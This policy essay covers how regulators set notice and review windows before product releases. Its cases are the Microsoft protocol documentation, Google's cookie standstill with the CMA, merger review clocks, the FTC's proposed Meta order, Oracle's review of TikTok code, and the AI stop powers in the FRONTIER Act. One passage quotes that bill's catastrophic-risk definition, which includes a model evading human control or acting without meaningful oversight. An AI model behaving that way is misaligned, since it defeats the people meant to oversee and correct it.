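A notice can be useless even when it arrives on time. Another part of the Microsoft judgment covered communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange information with Microsoft's servers. From August 2002, Microsoft had to make these protocols available to other firms so that their servers could work with Windows as well as Microsoft's did. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Review of the Final Judgments* (2007), the government and several states called this the one area of the judgment that had been "fraught with difficulty since its inception".

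In February 2006, the Technical Committee identified 71 problems in Microsoft's documentation that were holding up its work, and Microsoft had 60 days to resolve each one. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2006), the committee found that only five of Microsoft's first 58 proposed fixes completely solved the problem. The success rate rose to 35% for the next 17 fixes and about 66% for the 37 after that, once Microsoft had assigned senior engineers to the work. By then Microsoft had concluded that fixing one problem at a time would not make the documents satisfactory in the foreseeable future, and it decided to rewrite large parts of them.

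Microsoft gave a believable reason for the difficulty in its part of the same report. It was documenting the technology after the fact, often when the engineers who had built it had moved to other work or left the company. For new protocols, it planned to include documentation in the product development process. I think this is the most useful finding in the record for anyone writing a notice requirement.

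 A firm that writes its notice while it builds the product can still ask the people who know the answers.

The rewrite would take longer than the time left on the judgment, all of which was due to expire in November 2007. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Modify Final Judgment* (2006), the parties therefore asked for two more years for the protocol provisions. The federal duty to publish interfaces by the beta date lapsed on schedule. The government wanted the protocol provisions to work for the full period intended, and it didn't accuse Microsoft of willful violations. Microsoft also agreed to credit licensees with all the royalties they owed until the documents were substantially complete, which gave it a reason to finish them quickly.

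Meanwhile, Microsoft's product kept changing. A filing in *United States of America et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2007), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, reports that Microsoft had to add a milestone and almost two months to the schedule to cover extra protocols. Some were new in Longhorn Server, its next server system, and Microsoft had overlooked others.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2009) records that by April 2009 the documentation ran to nearly 30,000 pages and more than 600 employees and contract staff were working on it. The parties agreed to extend the judgment by 18 months, to May 2011. The Technical Committee was to stop submitting new problems on 1 January 2011, and in December it found far more than anyone had expected, leaving 6,018 open on New Year's Eve. Microsoft and the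 committee resolved nearly all of them in under four months. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011), the government and the states found the documents complete and good enough. By then more than eight and a half years had passed since the duty began, and the judgment had lasted eight and a half years instead of the planned five.

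The interface disclosures tied to betas caused much less trouble than the protocols. In May 2006 the government and the states had nothing to report about them, although the Technical Committee was still checking them for Vista. This mildly supports beta deadlines, but the two duties differed in more than timing, and the protocols were probably harder to document. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) gives a favorable view of the judgment as a whole, but the department was assessing its own settlement.

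The committee often didn't need to wait for formal disclosure. It tested development builds of Vista and Internet Explorer 7, and the government and the states discussed the browser's new search box with Microsoft months before it appeared in a consumer beta. A monitor with an office on the company's campus and access to its source code can learn of a change long before notice is due. Such close monitoring is practical for one firm under a judgment but hardly practical for every firm in an industry.

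The extensions also raised the question of how to treat releases near the end of an obligation. The parties agreed in 2009 that a forthcoming version of Windows would not by itself justify a further extension, because Microsoft would always be working on one. They also confirmed that the judgment didn't cover a version that first went on sale after the judgment expired. This was fair to Microsoft, but it lets a firm with a nearly finished product avoid the duty by delaying release a few weeks. A drafter concerned about this can apply the duty to any product that reaches outside testers before the expiry date.

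### What a usable notice contains

The Microsoft judgment required documentation to include all the information that a person of ordinary skill in the field would need to use the interfaces effectively. The Technical Committee tested the protocol documents by trying to build working software from them. A reviewer can test a notice in a similar way by asking whether an outsider could begin the review using only the notice.

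For a product review, that takes at least five items. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Weak entry | Usable entry |
|---|---|---|
| Version | "The spring update" | Version 8.2, build 4417 |
| Freeze date | "Nearly final" | 3 March; after that only security fixes, each of which the firm will report |
| Changes since the last review | "Better recommendations" | All 14 changes since version 7.9, including two that are built in but switched off |
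| Test results | "Passed internal testing" | Every test run on build 4417, with the failures, and a list of planned tests that the firm skipped |
| Planned release date | "Second quarter" | 1 May for 1% of users, 15 May for everyone |

The firm has to identify the version precisely enough for the reviewer to check later that the firm released what it submitted. A build number can identify a version of ordinary software, and a fingerprint of the weights can identify a version of an AI model.

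Because the version under review no longer changes after the freeze date, the reviewer knows that the test results will still apply at launch, and the firm knows what it has to answer for. Microsoft had a similar protection in another part of the judgment, which required it to let users and PC makers choose rival middleware. Its duties for each new Windows version depended on which Microsoft middleware products existed seven months before the last beta, so a product added later couldn't disrupt that version's design. A notice that forbids security fixes after the freeze would be dangerous. It's enough for firms to report each fix and repeat the tests it could affect.

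The list of changes should start from the last reviewed version, which may be several releases back. If it starts from the last release, a firm can spread a large change over five small updates and never describe the whole change. The list should also come from the firm's own software records where possible, because people forget things, as when Microsoft overlooked protocols.

Test results need to come from the frozen version. Reassuring results from an earlier build may be weak evidence about the product users will get. Failed tests are the most useful results for a reviewer with limited time, because they show where to look first.

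The release date should cover each stage of a gradual rollout, because even the first 1% of users are real users. If the date slips, the delay does not harm the reviewer. If the firm wants to launch earlier than planned, it should have to send a corrected notice and still leave the full notice period.

It also helps for the notice to name someone who can get answers, such as an engineer with enough authority to pull colleagues off other work when the reviewer has a question. The modified Microsoft judgment required the company to keep a senior vice president, Robert Muglia, in charge of the rewrite and to make him available to the court. The clock should start only when the notice is complete, as with the waiting periods for acquisitions and OpenAI's notices to California.

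## Setting the length of the review window

Once a firm has sent a complete notice, the reviewer needs time to study it and the firm needs to know when it can launch. A drafter has to set both the number of days for the review and the rules for when the clock starts, pauses and ends. Negotiations focus mostly on the number of days, but the clock rules can change the actual length of a review by months.

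### Google's promise to wait

The best-documented standstill for a product change concerns cookies in Google's Chrome browser. A cookie is a small piece of information that a website stores in a user's browser. A third-party cookie comes from a site other than the one the user is visiting, such as that of an advertising company with an ad on a newspaper's page. If the company has ads on thousands of sites, its cookie lets it recognize the same person on all of them.

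Google planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome and replace them with its own tools, called the Privacy Sandbox. The change could have improved privacy, but Google's advertising rivals depended on the cookies, while Google could fall back on data from its own services. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in January 2021 and closed it a year later in return for binding promises (*Decision to accept commitments offered by Google*, 2022). The promises bound one firm, as a consent order does, but they were meant to prevent harm from a planned change, and the CMA accepted them without deciding whether Google had broken the law.

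Google (2022) committed to wait at least 60 days after telling the CMA that it intended to remove third-party cookies before removing them. Google chose when to give this notice, and therefore when the standstill began. The CMA could extend the standstill to 120 days by asking, without giving a reason. Google could also extend it voluntarily.

Other companies wanted stricter terms, according to the CMA's *Notice of intention to accept modified commitments offered by Google* (2021). Five respondents to a consultation wanted the standstill to start only after some further condition was met, such as tests proving that the replacement tools were adequate. Four wanted a minimum of 120 days, and another wanted 180. The CMA rejected all these requests. It wanted a single clear trigger, and it expected to follow the project so closely beforehand that 120 days would be enough. It also worried that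 a longer standstill could delay useful technology.

The CMA was probably right about the trigger. If the review window could open only once the new tools were adequate, the two sides would have had to settle the review's main question before the review began.

### What counted as removal

Under the commitments, "removal" meant that Chrome either stopped supporting third-party cookies or cleared them more often than every 90 days, whichever came first. Without the second part, Google could have deleted the cookies every night without this counting as removal. Advertisers could then not have linked an ad seen on 1 March to a purchase by the same person on 20 March, and the cookies would have lost much of their value.

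Google also agreed to delay two related changes. Until it removed the cookies, it would not enforce a cap on the identifying information that websites could collect from the browser. It also would not hide users' IP addresses before then unless it made reasonable efforts to help websites keep fighting spam and fraud. Without these commitments, Google could have removed some alternatives to cookies before the standstill started.

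The definition still didn't say how large a test could become before it counted as removal. In early 2024 Google began turning off third-party cookies for 1% of Chrome users. Chrome had arguably ended its support for the cookies for those users, but the CMA (2024) treated the change as a test and not as the start of removal. This was sensible, since the CMA needed the results. A drafter could set a limit, for example by allowing tests on up to 1% of users for six months.

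A harder case followed in July 2024, when Google announced it would ask users whether to keep third-party cookies instead of removing them for everyone. If most people had said no, the effect on advertisers could have been close to removal, but Chrome would still have supported the cookies. The CMA thought its competition concerns remained and the commitments would have to change. It was still discussing the changes with Google when Google dropped the plan to ask users in April 2025. A drafter could cover such a plan by defining removal partly by its effect, for example by including any change likely to make the cookies unavailable for more than a certain share of browsing.

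### What the CMA could do in 60 days

During the standstill, the CMA planned to study test results, do its own analysis and consult publishers, advertisers and other affected companies. It didn't expect the change to leave everyone's revenue intact. It would consider the losses alongside the privacy benefits, and whether advertising companies could reduce the losses over time as they learned to use the new tools.

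If the CMA still had concerns, it could formally notify Google after consulting the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. Google then had to work on the concerns without delay and report how it had responded. If the two sides couldn't agree before the standstill ended, the CMA could reopen its investigation and, if necessary, impose interim measures, temporary orders that apply during an investigation.

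Doing all this in 60 days was realistic only because most of the work was supposed to happen earlier. Google and the CMA met at least monthly, and the CMA helped to design the tests. If Google refused to run a test in the way the CMA wanted, the CMA could reopen the case after 20 working days. Google also had to test its new tools in combination before it could start the standstill, although the CMA had refused to require good results. The CMA explained in a blog post, *Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2023), that it wanted to deal with design problems and collect evidence before the standstill.

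The main industry testing period ran from January to June 2024. Those six months were three times the minimum standstill and longer than the 120-day maximum. If testing had started only with Google's notice, the CMA would have had to decide without the results.

Google also paid for a monitor, which the commitments called a monitoring trustee. The CMA's case page, *Investigation into Google's 'Privacy Sandbox' browser changes*, records that the CMA approved the Dutch bank ING for this role in March 2022. ING later hired S-RM, a consultancy, as its technical expert. Their job was to check that Google kept its promises on the use of data and on equal treatment of rivals, partly by reviewing Google's logs of access to certain datasets and its records of design decisions. They had no formal role in the standstill or the tests. But the CMA would have learned in advance from their quarterly reports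 how well Google's internal controls worked, which would have left more of the 60 days for studying the effect on the market.

The end of the window was less well designed. Google had promised only to wait until the standstill expired. If the CMA objected on the last day, the standstill clause itself would not have stopped Google from removing the cookies the next morning, before the CMA could impose interim measures. One industry association warned that reopening the case would take too long, partly because the CMA's board met only once a month. The CMA answered that not every decision needed a formal board meeting and that it expected to act promptly. It might well have, but a drafter can remove the doubt by adding a sentence that extends the standstill by 20 working days if the reviewer objects before the deadline, so that the reviewer can seek an order.

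### The standstill that never began

The CMA (2024) reported in April 2024 that Google had not yet triggered the standstill. Three months later Google gave up its plan to remove the cookies, so the CMA (2025) released it from the commitments in October 2025. The standstill almost certainly never began, since only a notice of removal could start it.

The case therefore can't show how long a 60-day review takes in practice. Nobody knows whether the CMA would have asked for the extra 60 days, or whether Google would have waited if the two sides had still disagreed at the end.

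Google's phase-out of third-party cookies does show that a review can delay a change before the review window opens. In June 2021, Google expected to phase out the cookies between the middle and the end of 2023. By the time of the CMA's *Q3 2023 update report*, the date had moved to the second half of 2024, and the CMA was keen to avoid further delays as long as Google dealt with its concerns. In April 2024, Google and the CMA agreed to postpone the phase-out again, to early 2025, so that they could resolve the remaining issues and take account of the test results.

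The CMA's review clearly contributed to that last postponement, but it was probably not the only cause. Google's *Update on the plan for phase-out of third-party cookies on Chrome* (2024) also mentioned the difficulty of reconciling conflicting feedback from the industry, regulators and developers. Because Google had given only a range of dates, the postponement could have been anything from a few weeks to more than six months. Measuring the added delay by counting the days of the standstill would give zero, which is certainly too low.

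The release also ended Google's duty to wait. All fifteen organizations that responded to the CMA's consultation opposed the release, and several feared that Google could change its mind again. One publisher suggested thresholds that would automatically bring the commitments back, but the CMA replied that it had no legal means to do so. If Google revived its plan in 2027, it would not have to give the CMA 60 days' notice, although the commitments were originally due to last until February 2028.

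The CMA's main reason for not keeping the commitments in force was the burden of monitoring and compliance. That is a good reason to end monthly meetings and quarterly reports about a plan that no longer exists. But a duty only to give notice and wait requires almost no work while the firm has no such plan, so a drafter could keep that duty until the original end date.

### How merger reviews handle hard cases

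US merger law has used short review windows for decades. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires every company to notify the FTC and the Department of Justice before completing an acquisition above a certain size.

The companies usually have to wait 30 days after filing. The period is 15 days for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers cash directly to shareholders, and for some sales in bankruptcy. If the agency needs longer, it can issue a second request, a demand for much more information. The companies must then wait 30 days after substantially complying (10 days for a cash tender offer). If the agency sends the request on day 30 and the companies take 120 days to answer it, the earliest they can complete the deal is day 180.

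The agencies issue second requests for about 2 to 3 percent of reported deals, so most companies wait a month or less, and the few difficult deals take much longer. Google's standstill was less flexible because the CMA could not extend it beyond 120 days, even if Google took three months to answer a question.

In US merger reviews, companies sometimes agree to wait longer than the law requires. A buyer can withdraw its filing and submit it again, which gives the agency another 30 days and may spare the buyer a second request. Companies that do receive one often sign a timing agreement, promising not to close the deal until some time after they comply, commonly 60 to 90 days. This suggests that a firm may be glad to offer more time if the alternative is a lawsuit, although the CMA thought Google was unlikely to have an incentive to extend the standstill for longer than necessary.

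When the FTC settles a merger case, it can also require an individual company to wait before completing future acquisitions. Under a prior-notice clause, the company must tell the FTC about certain future acquisitions, even if they are too small for the general law to cover. The company then usually waits 30 days, or longer if the FTC asks for more information. A prior-approval clause is stricter, because the company can't complete the deal until the FTC agrees. The public gets 30 days to comment on the company's application, but the FTC has no fixed deadline for its decision.

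The FTC largely stopped using prior approval clauses in 1995, then announced in 2021 that it would again routinely require them, for at least ten years per order. A company already under such an order remains bound even if the policy changes, unless the FTC modifies the order.

Under the European Union's merger rules, the European Commission has 25 working days for a first review and 90 more if it opens an in-depth one, with limited extensions.

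| Review | Basic window | How it can get longer | If the reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cookie standstill | 60 days | To 120 days if the CMA asks, or longer if Google chooses | Google may go ahead |
| US merger law | Usually 30 days | A second request extends it until 30 days after the companies comply | The companies may go ahead, but the agency can still sue later |
| FTC prior-notice clause | Usually 30 days | A request for information usually extends it until 30 days after the answer | The company may go ahead, but the FTC can still sue later |
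| FTC prior-approval clause | No fixed period | Not applicable | The company must keep waiting |
| EU merger rules | 25 working days | An in-depth review adds 90 working days, and missing information can stop the clock | The deal has deemed clearance |

### Writing the rules for the clock

The simplest choice is between calendar days and working days, and it matters most for short windows. If a firm gives ten calendar days' notice on Monday 2 November 2026, a reviewer in England has eight working days, but the same notice on Wednesday 23 December leaves only four. Holidays make much less difference to a window of 60 days, and calendar days are easier to count. The Google commitments used calendar days for the standstill and working days for disputes. Working days are safer for any window shorter than about three weeks.

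If the clock starts only when a notice is complete, a reviewer could hold up a launch by finding one more thing missing every week. The reviewer should therefore have a short time, perhaps five working days, to list everything missing. If it sends no list, the notice counts as complete from the day it arrived. If it sends one, the clock starts when the firm has supplied the items on it. The reviewer can still ask about other things later, but this doesn't reset the start date.

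The reviewer may ask more questions after the window opens, which raises the problem of tolling, or whether to pause the clock until the firm answers. One respondent in the Google case wanted the CMA to be able to restart the standstill if Google's information was missing or misleading. The CMA saw no need, partly because giving it false or misleading information is a crime, but that offence does not address slow answers.

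If the window is 60 days, the reviewer asks an important question on day 20, and the firm answers on day 45, the time the reviewer has left depends on the tolling rule.

| Rule | Window ends on | Days left after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The clock keeps running | Day 60 | 15 |
| The clock stops until the firm answers | Day 85 | 40 |
| The firm has 7 days to answer before the clock stops | Day 78 | 33 |
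| The window ends 30 days after the answer | Day 75 | 30 |
| The window starts again after the answer | Day 105 | 60 |

The seven-day rule in the third row is probably the fairest. The reviewer can't delay a launch just by asking questions, because the firm loses time only if it takes more than a week to answer. A full restart is too harsh for a late answer, but it makes sense if the firm submitted false information or changed the product during the review, because the reviewer may have to repeat most of its work.

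Extensions should be limited in length, and the reviewer should have to request them by a set deadline and give a reason. The CMA could have asked for its extra 60 days at any time before the standstill ended, even on day 59, when Google might already have told thousands of advertisers what would happen the next week. A better rule would require the reviewer to ask by day 45 and briefly explain what work remains. The firm should always be free to offer more time.

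The reviewer should also be able to end a review early. Under the commitments, Google had to wait at least 60 days, with no express provision for going ahead sooner even if the CMA was satisfied after ten. US merger law allows early termination at the agencies' discretion. The agencies suspended it for ordinary filings in February 2021 and restored it only in 2025, so in the meantime even harmless deals generally had to wait the full period. A firm that plans its launches around early termination risks delay, since the reviewer may stop granting it.

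A review rule also has to specify what happens if the reviewer hasn't responded when the window ends. US merger law takes a middle course between deemed clearance, which treats silence as approval, and prior approval, which treats it as refusal. Under this approach, which is usually the best one for product reviews, the firm may launch when the window ends, but it can't claim that the reviewer has approved the product, and the reviewer can still act if a problem appears later. Treating silence as refusal can be justified for a firm that has repeatedly broken its promises, but in an industry-wide rule it would let one understaffed office hold up every company's releases.

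With these rules in place, the drafter can estimate the length of the window by adding up the time the reviewer needs for each task after the notice arrives. Suppose reading takes 10 days, a round of questions 10, repeating the most important tests 20, and writing a conclusion 5, for a total of 45 days. If the reviewer can observe the firm's tests beforehand, as the CMA could, it may not need to repeat them, and 25 days would be enough. For an AI model, the total would probably depend most on how long outside testers need.

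A first window of 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 days, seems a reasonable starting point for most product changes. As in merger control, the reviewer could clear easy cases in the first month and use the second for difficult ones.

### Changes that cannot wait

A fixed standstill can be dangerous. If attackers are using a flaw in a product to steal passwords, the firm must be able to fix it immediately, even if the fix is a change that would normally need 60 days' notice. It must also be able to roll back a faulty release to an earlier version just as quickly. If Google had removed third-party cookies and thousands of websites had stopped working, waiting two months to restore the cookies would have prolonged the disruption.

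Google's standstill clause had no exception for emergencies. This mattered little for a change that Google had been planning for years, but a similar clause for ordinary software would need one. In another clause of the commitments, Google promised not to change the policies of its advertising products to restrict customers' use of rival technologies before it removed the cookies, except as required by law or in "exceptional circumstances", which it had to discuss with the CMA. The commitments did not define those circumstances, so Google could have argued that many situations qualified.

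Security is an especially tempting excuse because outsiders often can't check the claim. In 2025 Google assured the CMA that it would not materially reduce the information available to other companies in Chrome's standard mode, but reserved the right to respond to specific privacy and security issues. One association worried that Google might gradually change its data practices in the name of security, and a consulting firm thought Google's justification had already shifted from privacy to security. The CMA saw no evidence that Google was planning such changes. Still, the allegations about Zoom's "minor bug fixes" show that the label on a release may reveal little about what changed.

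A workable exception lets the firm act first and explain soon afterwards. The deadlines below are suggestions.

| Step | Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Immediately | The firm makes the smallest change that deals with the danger |
| First notice | 24 hours after the change | The firm tells the reviewer what it changed, what the danger was and who approved the change |
| Full notice | 10 working days after the change | The firm sends its evidence of the danger, its test results and its reasons for not waiting |
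| Later review | 30 days after the full notice | The reviewer decides whether the firm used the exception properly and whether the change needs an ordinary review |

The first notice can be a single page, because the engineers who could write a longer one are busy fixing the problem. It should also be confidential, since a public description of a flaw could help attackers before all users have the fix.

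The most important limit is the requirement to make the smallest change that works. Suppose a browser maker discovers that attackers are hijacking accounts through one advertising network's cookies. It can block that network's cookies immediately. Blocking all third-party cookies would also stop the attack, but that is the change the firm was supposed to wait 60 days to make. The firm should be allowed to block them all only if no narrower fix works, and only until it has one.

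Rollbacks also need a limit. The firm should be able to return at once to the last reviewed version, while keeping any security fixes made since. An older or unreviewed version may have problems of its own. Relaunching the withdrawn release after repairs requires a new notice, like any other release, though the review can be shorter if little has changed.

Several other rules make it harder to push ordinary releases through the exception:

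- A competitor's launch, a missed deadline or a promise to investors is not an emergency.
- The firm may not add new features to an emergency fix.
- If the full notice doesn't arrive on time, the firm must withdraw the change, unless this would put users in danger again.
- If the reviewer finds that there was no emergency, the release counts as a breach of the standstill from its first day.

It is better to track how often a firm uses the emergency exception than to set a strict cap on emergency fixes, because a firm that had used up its allowance might leave a serious flaw unfixed. Most security fixes are too small to need a review, so only a few should depend on the exception. If a firm makes 20 reviewable changes in a year and calls eight of them emergencies, the reviewer should look at all eight together. The firm may be abusing the exception, or its products may have a serious security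 problem.

A monitor who works with one firm can take a phone call on a Sunday night and warn that a proposed fix goes too far. An agency that oversees a whole industry can't do this for every company, so an industry-wide rule has to define emergencies precisely enough for an engineer to apply the definition without help.

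## Deciding whether the reviewer can stop a release

If a reviewer finds a serious problem during the review window, whether the release is delayed depends on the reviewer's powers. These range from a right to receive a letter to a right to block the release. Microsoft's Technical Committee could not block a release, and the CMA would have had to reopen its investigation to delay Google beyond the standstill. In 2023 the FTC tried to give Meta's assessor much more power, and US lawmakers are now debating who should be able to block an AI model.

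### Six powers, from a letter to a veto

A reviewer can miss a dangerous product or object to a harmless one. If the reviewer can only give advice, a wrong objection does the firm little harm, because the firm can ignore it. But the firm can also ignore a correct objection, and then the public suffers the harm. The stronger the reviewer's powers, the more a wrong objection harms the firm and its customers.

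| Power | Who bears the cost of a mistake | How a dispute ends |
|---|---|---|
| Receive notice | The public, because the reviewer can't act even on a danger it sees | The agency or court behind the order decides whether notice was due and complete |
| Comment | Mostly the public, if the firm ignores good advice | The firm decides |
| Require a written answer | The firm loses some staff time; the public bears the harm if the answer is evasive | The firm decides, but leaves a record of its reasons |
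| Refer the matter to an agency or court | The firm pays for lawyers after a wrong referral; the public bears any harm while the case goes on | The agency or court decides |
| Hold the release for a fixed time | The firm and its customers bear a limited delay | The firm can ask an official or a court to lift the hold, or wait for it to end |
| Refuse the release | The firm and its customers bear a loss with no end date | The firm has to appeal |

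The last two powers differ mainly in who has to go to court. A hold ends by itself, so a reviewer who still objects must persuade someone else before it expires. After a refusal, the firm must make the case for release, and its product stays off the market in the meantime.

A duty to answer in writing can be quite effective, even though it looks weak. One example is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main AI safety bill before Congress. The largest AI developers would each have to hire a licensed private reviewer, which the bill calls an independent verification organization. After receiving the reviewer's report, the developer would have 14 days to describe how it will carry out the recommended fixes. The reviewer would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this is enough. The developer could still do too little, but it would have to report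 the reviewer's opinion to a senior Commerce Department official within 30 days of the original report, so the official would soon know.

### The FTC's proposal for Meta

On 3 May 2023, the FTC began a proceeding to replace the 2020 order under which Facebook, now Meta, reviews its own product changes. The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* would allow Meta to introduce new or modified products, services or features only if the assessor's latest report showed that the company's privacy program met every requirement and had no material gaps. If the report showed material gaps, Meta could not introduce any of these until the assessor confirmed in writing to the FTC that the company had fully fixed them.

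One exception would let Meta repair security flaws and fix code to keep existing features working. The other would let it introduce a product whose only purpose was to protect users' information, if it gave the FTC a written description 30 days before release and the assessor approved the release in writing.

This power is very strong but oddly targeted, because it depends on the state of the whole privacy program rather than the product awaiting release. A gap in staff training could delay a harmless photo filter. After a clean report, Meta could launch a risky product with only its own internal review, as it does now. Full assessments would come every two years, so one clean report could let Meta keep launching products for about that long, even if the program got worse a month later.

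A freeze that lasted three months while Meta made a repair would also hold up about 5,400 changes at its most recent rate of 1,800 reviews a month, minus any that qualified for the exceptions. The clause sets no deadline for the assessor to confirm a repair and no procedure for Meta to challenge a refusal. An assessor who knows that calling a problem "material" will stop nearly all of a client's launches may hesitate to do so. Meta would choose the assessor, but a committee of its board and an FTC official would both have to approve the choice.

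The proposal would also require Meta to have the necessary safeguards working by launch for products with material privacy risks, test them within 60 days after launch and add any missing ones within 90 days. It would ban Meta from using data about people under 18 for targeted advertising or to train its algorithms.

### What the FTC alleged

The FTC's case has three parts. First, it alleged that Meta had failed to set up an effective privacy program. It relied on the assessor's report for October 2020 to April 2021, which found gaps and weaknesses. In the agency's view, these together created substantial risks to the public. The public version does not show how many gaps and weaknesses there were or which areas they affected.

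Second, Facebook promised in April 2018 that apps would stop receiving a user's nonpublic data if the user had not opened them for 90 days. The FTC alleged that in some cases apps kept receiving the data, and that the false promise lasted until June 2020.

The third allegation concerns Messenger Kids, a chat and video-calling app for children under 13. Facebook had told parents that children could talk only to contacts the parents had approved. Between June 2018 and July 2019, coding errors let some children join group chats with unapproved contacts. Other errors affected group video calls, because the safeguards did not work with a feature for adding people to a call in progress.

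A review of the individual feature could have caught the video-call error if someone had tried the feature with a child's account. Certification of the whole privacy program could easily have missed it. The error predates the 2020 order, so it provides little evidence about how well that order's reviews work.

### Meta's reply and the court cases

Meta answered on 1 April 2024, after several extensions, with expert reports and sworn declarations. It called the FTC's factual findings inaccurate or incomplete and introduced facts of its own. Meta had separately rejected the agency's reading of the assessor's report. The FTC has not yet ruled on these disputes because it decided to address the legal objections first.

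The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, issued on 10 January 2025, rejected four of those objections.

| Meta's argument | The FTC's answer |
|---|---|
| The law lets the agency change orders that follow a hearing, and a consent order involves no hearing | The law covers any order issued under the same section, including one where the firm waived its hearing |
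| An FTC rule requires settlements to say that the agency can change them, and the 2020 order lacks those words | The power comes from the statute, and Facebook's original 2011 agreement does contain the words |
| The proceeding punishes alleged violations, which only a court may do | The agency is seeking new terms for the future and cannot impose penalties this way |
| A settlement is a contract, and Facebook paid $5 billion to end the matter | The order serves the public interest, and paying a penalty does not protect a firm from later changes |

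Meta's point about finality has some merit, since a firm may settle less readily if the agency can seek much stricter terms three years later. But to change an order, the agency has to show that changes in the facts or the law, or the public interest, require it, and Meta could appeal.

The FTC was judging its own authority, so the courts' view matters more. Meta first asked Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the 2020 settlement, to stop the proceeding. He decided in November 2023 that he had no jurisdiction, because his court had ordered the company to pay the penalty and accept the FTC's changes but had not made the privacy terms part of its own order. Meta appealed, and the appeals court heard the case in November 2024.

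In a second lawsuit, Meta argued that the proceeding violates the Constitution, including the right to a jury trial. In March 2024, Judge Randolph Moss refused to halt the proceeding while that case continued, and the appeals court also refused later that month. Moss did not dismiss the case, because a pending Supreme Court decision about another agency's in-house proceedings could have affected it.

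When the FTC issued its January 2025 decision, the jurisdiction appeal and the constitutional case were undecided. The agency had not ruled on whether the facts justified any change, and the proposed terms were not in force. Drafters who cite the case should check for later rulings.

By then, the proceeding had taken 618 days to settle some preliminary legal questions. Meta would have reviewed about 24,000 product changes internally in that time, at the rate of 1,200 reviews a month it reported in 2024. An agency that may need the power to stop a release should therefore include it in the original order, when the firm has the most reason to agree.

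### Oracle and TikTok's source code

In August 2022, the video app TikTok, then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, submitted a draft agreement to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that examines foreign investments for security risks. According to TikTok's May 2024 petition to the federal appeals court in Washington, the reviewer, the American software company Oracle, would have inspected the app's source code, and the government could have suspended the app in the United States after certain violations. Under TikTok's plan, Oracle would also have compiled the code into a working app and delivered it to the app stores.

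That last step would give Oracle a practical veto. Because only Oracle could build an update, the firm couldn't release one over Oracle's objections, as it could if Oracle only sent a letter. The step would also help ensure that users got the code Oracle had inspected.

The draft never became a binding agreement. TikTok said it had voluntarily carried out much of the plan and spent more than $2 billion on it, but the government did not think the terms were strong enough or that it could monitor compliance. The government told the court that the code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated reviewing it would take three years. That is about 1.8 million lines a day, so software would have to do nearly all of the checking. Later reviews could concentrate on changes, although a small change can activate something hidden in old, unexamined code.

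Congress instead passed a law in April 2024 that required ByteDance to sell the app or lose the US market, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A year later, a new joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took over the security of the US app. TikTok's January 2026 announcement names Oracle as the security partner that helps the venture review and validate source code on an ongoing basis, but it doesn't mention a right for Oracle to refuse a release. Oracle also owns 15% of the venture, so it would lose money if it held up a profitable update.

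### Who could block an AI model

The AI bills in Congress would bind a whole industry, so lawmakers can't use a settlement or one firm's past conduct to justify a stop power. The FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It does not make developers wait for a review before they release a model.

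The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A private reviewer who concludes that a model poses an imminent risk of this kind must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

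The Secretary could then issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. In an extreme case, the Secretary could issue the order before giving the developer that chance.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order and must obey it |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Latest date for a ruling, if the developer asked on day 10 |
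| 45 | The provisional order ends unless the Secretary has issued a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 ends unless the Secretary makes a new finding and renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order. A developer that requests a hearing on the order's first day could limit the provisional order to at most 37 days, because the ruling is due within 30 days and the order ends a week after the ruling. Courts could review the order before it became final only on constitutional questions. The developer therefore bears most of the harm from a mistaken order in the first six weeks. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

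The word "imminent" could lead to disputes. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", but a risk can be present long before any harm occurs. On a broad reading, a model that could help someone build a weapon next year presents a risk today. A developer's lawyer would answer that "imminent" ordinarily means about to happen. Congress should specify in the bill which reading applies, because a review before release mostly deals with harm that is not about to happen.

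The bill also has a gap between the reviewer's warning and the Secretary's order. A developer could release the model during those 72 hours, or while the Secretary was still reading. If the developer released the weights for anyone to download, a later order couldn't retrieve the copies. Adding one sentence to the bill could fix this by requiring the developer to wait ten days after a warning before releasing the model, unless the Secretary clears it sooner.

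Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has supported several versions of a stop power. In June 2026 it asked Congress to give the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments, as Quartz (2026) reported. A confidential draft bill Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes a threshold in the bill for deaths and damage similar to the FRONTIER Act's, but a very different procedure. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case before it could block a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Private evaluators would register with the department but would not need a license, and they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

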